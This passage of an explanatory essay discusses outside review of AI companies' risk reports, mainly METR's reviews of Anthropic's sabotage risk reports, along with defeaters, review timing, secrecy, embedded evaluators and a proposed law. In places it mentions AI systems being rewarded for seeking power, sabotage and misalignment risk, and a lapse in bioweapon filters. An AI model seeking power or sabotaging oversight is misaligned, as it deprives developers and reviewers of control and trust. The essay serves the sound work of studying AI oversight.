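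Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic and METR were therefore like the two forecasters who both wrote 20 per cent for different reasons, and a reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed their dispute over the report's evidence.

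METR published two versions of this review, one assessing the document as METR received it and one allowing for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the first. Publishing both keeps a record of the problems the reviewer found, which would be lost if a company quietly corrected its text and the reviewer then dropped the complaint.

### Defeaters

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in the argument, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim, and each kind needs a different reply. Reviewers record a defeater beside the part of the argument it concerns, and it stays open until somebody answers it.

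| What the defeater attacks | Example from METR's review of the survey | What a good reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| The claim (a rebutting defeater) | One of the 16 participants never gave the answer that Anthropic reported | A correction, or direct evidence that the claim is true |
| The evidence (an undermining defeater) | The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent | New evidence without the fault, or an argument that works without the survey |
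| The step from evidence to claim (an undercutting defeater) | AI that cannot fully replace researchers might still speed up research enormously | The missing argument, or a narrower conclusion |

Restating confidence in a claim does not answer an objection to it, and some replies settle only part of an objection. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes one such exchange. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR wanted to know more about the results. Anthropic supplied them and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but said that people had checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced the issue from significant to minor but kept it on its list of issues.

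A developer's honest reply to reviewers can also raise a new doubt. Anthropic told METR that one alarming test result was partly due to faults in the experiment, and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed faults.

Defeaters work best against specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a review in which outsiders try to verify or falsify the developer's individual safety claims. Outsiders can run an experiment to test "the model cannot do this kind of task without help," but they can do little to test "the risk is very low." In the pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to identify which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out differently, in effect asking for its cruxes.

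### Early and late review

The pilot review lasted nearly ten weeks. The review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 took three weeks, from the first draft on 11 February 2026 to the version METR submitted for publication on 4 March. Neither review could have prevented a release, because the public was already using both models.

Waiting gave the reviewers more evidence. METR wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to cause a visible incident in that time. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If the reviewer thinks a dangerous model would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a visible incident within those weeks, a quiet period lowers the 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. If the reviewer puts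 that chance at only 10 per cent, the figure falls only to about 4.5 per cent.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside review should start earlier. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, so an outsider who tests only the finished model comes too late to catch them. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that outsider may never see those procedures.

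Late reviews also go out of date. When METR published its review of the research section in May 2026, it noted that the conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. As a compromise, reviewers could assess the outline of the argument before testing begins, when authors can still change what they measure, and revisit the conclusion after some months of use. This is like testing a scenario's main dates before writing the scenes, and nobody seems to have tried it on a company's risk report.

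### Secrecy and independence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for developers to withhold evidence: some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR accepted this reasoning in the pilot and agreed that publishing the deleted passages would plausibly have helped competitors.

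A reviewer who sees the deleted passages can at least tell readers whether they matter. METR checked whether Anthropic had marked each cut, whether it had given the true reason, and whether the missing text affected any dispute. For the 2026 sabotage report, METR found that Anthropic had labelled one cut as intellectual property when the passage was only commercially sensitive.

But readers still have to take much on trust. METR marked several objections to that report as resolved by private correspondence. Readers can see that METR raised and withdrew these objections, but they often can't see the information that changed its mind. They also can't read Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions in the pilot.

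The right to publish has expanded since then. In the pilot, Anthropic checked METR's text for confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. In the two reviews of early 2026, it could veto publication but did not. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never been published. Companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, though METR warned that the pilot behind it was not designed to provide robust accountability. In October 2026, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*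 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require them to remove certain sensitive details.

A veto could influence a review even if no one uses it, because a reviewer may soften a sentence that the company might object to. Reviewers who depend on the company's money have a reason to hold back, and those who don't may still want to be invited to the next review. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it, yet one of the evaluators it chose is Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies announce that each expects to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see. Reviewers would have less reason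 to please the company if a separate body chose them and paid them from a common fund.

Reviewers can also miss a problem because it lies outside their assignment. METR's review in May did not cover the parts of Anthropic's February report on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). It also gave one category of chemical and biological risk a less favourable rating than before (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Nobody knows whether a reviewer would have found the gap sooner. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's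 *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### The November 2026 proposal

All these reviews were voluntary. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making outside scrutiny a legal duty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced AI with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and slower frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases.

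Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They can watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, which solves much of the problem of late review. Amodei promised them in September, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later made the same promise. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. If he is right, the shortfall supports Amodei's argument that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

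David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that outside scrutiny is a fixed cost that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small company with many custom models cannot. A hypothetical review costing five million dollars a year would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns 50 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns ten million.

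The law could avoid much of this by exempting companies that don't build the most advanced models, and Amodei's outline is for frontier AI. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Exempting more small companies would weaken the charge of regulatory capture but leave more of those models unreviewed.

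*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather leave the matter to product liability. Liability spares companies the cost of a review and still punishes those that cause harm. But it works poorly for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, which are the outcomes these risk reports cover.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition pushes companies to be careless and thinks regulation can change their incentives, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This is an argument against letting companies choose their own reviewers. Neither critic's point settles whether outside reviews find errors, since a rule can work even if it benefits whoever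 wrote it.

### What anyone knows about the results

There is very little evidence that outside review makes risk estimates more accurate. The three METR reviews of Anthropic's reports are case records, with no comparison group of similar unreviewed reports. They document dozens of objections, several corrections and at least one important factual error in the reports. In all three, METR accepted the company's main conclusion. That could mean the conclusions were right, that the reviewers were too gentle, or that companies find it easier to invite reviewers while the risk is low.

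Later events have not settled the question either. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but it had released more capable models in between, so the February rating may have been correct at the time.

Companies could collect better evidence with little extra work. Before a review, the authors and reviewers could each privately write down probabilities for statements that can be checked within a year, such as that the company will discover a safeguard had been switched off. They could do so again after the review and score both sets once the outcomes are known. Several companies could also randomly choose which sections of their reports go to an outside reviewer, then compare how many errors are found after publication in the reviewed and unreviewed sections. With only a few reports a year, such a trial would need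 many companies and several years to produce a clear result.
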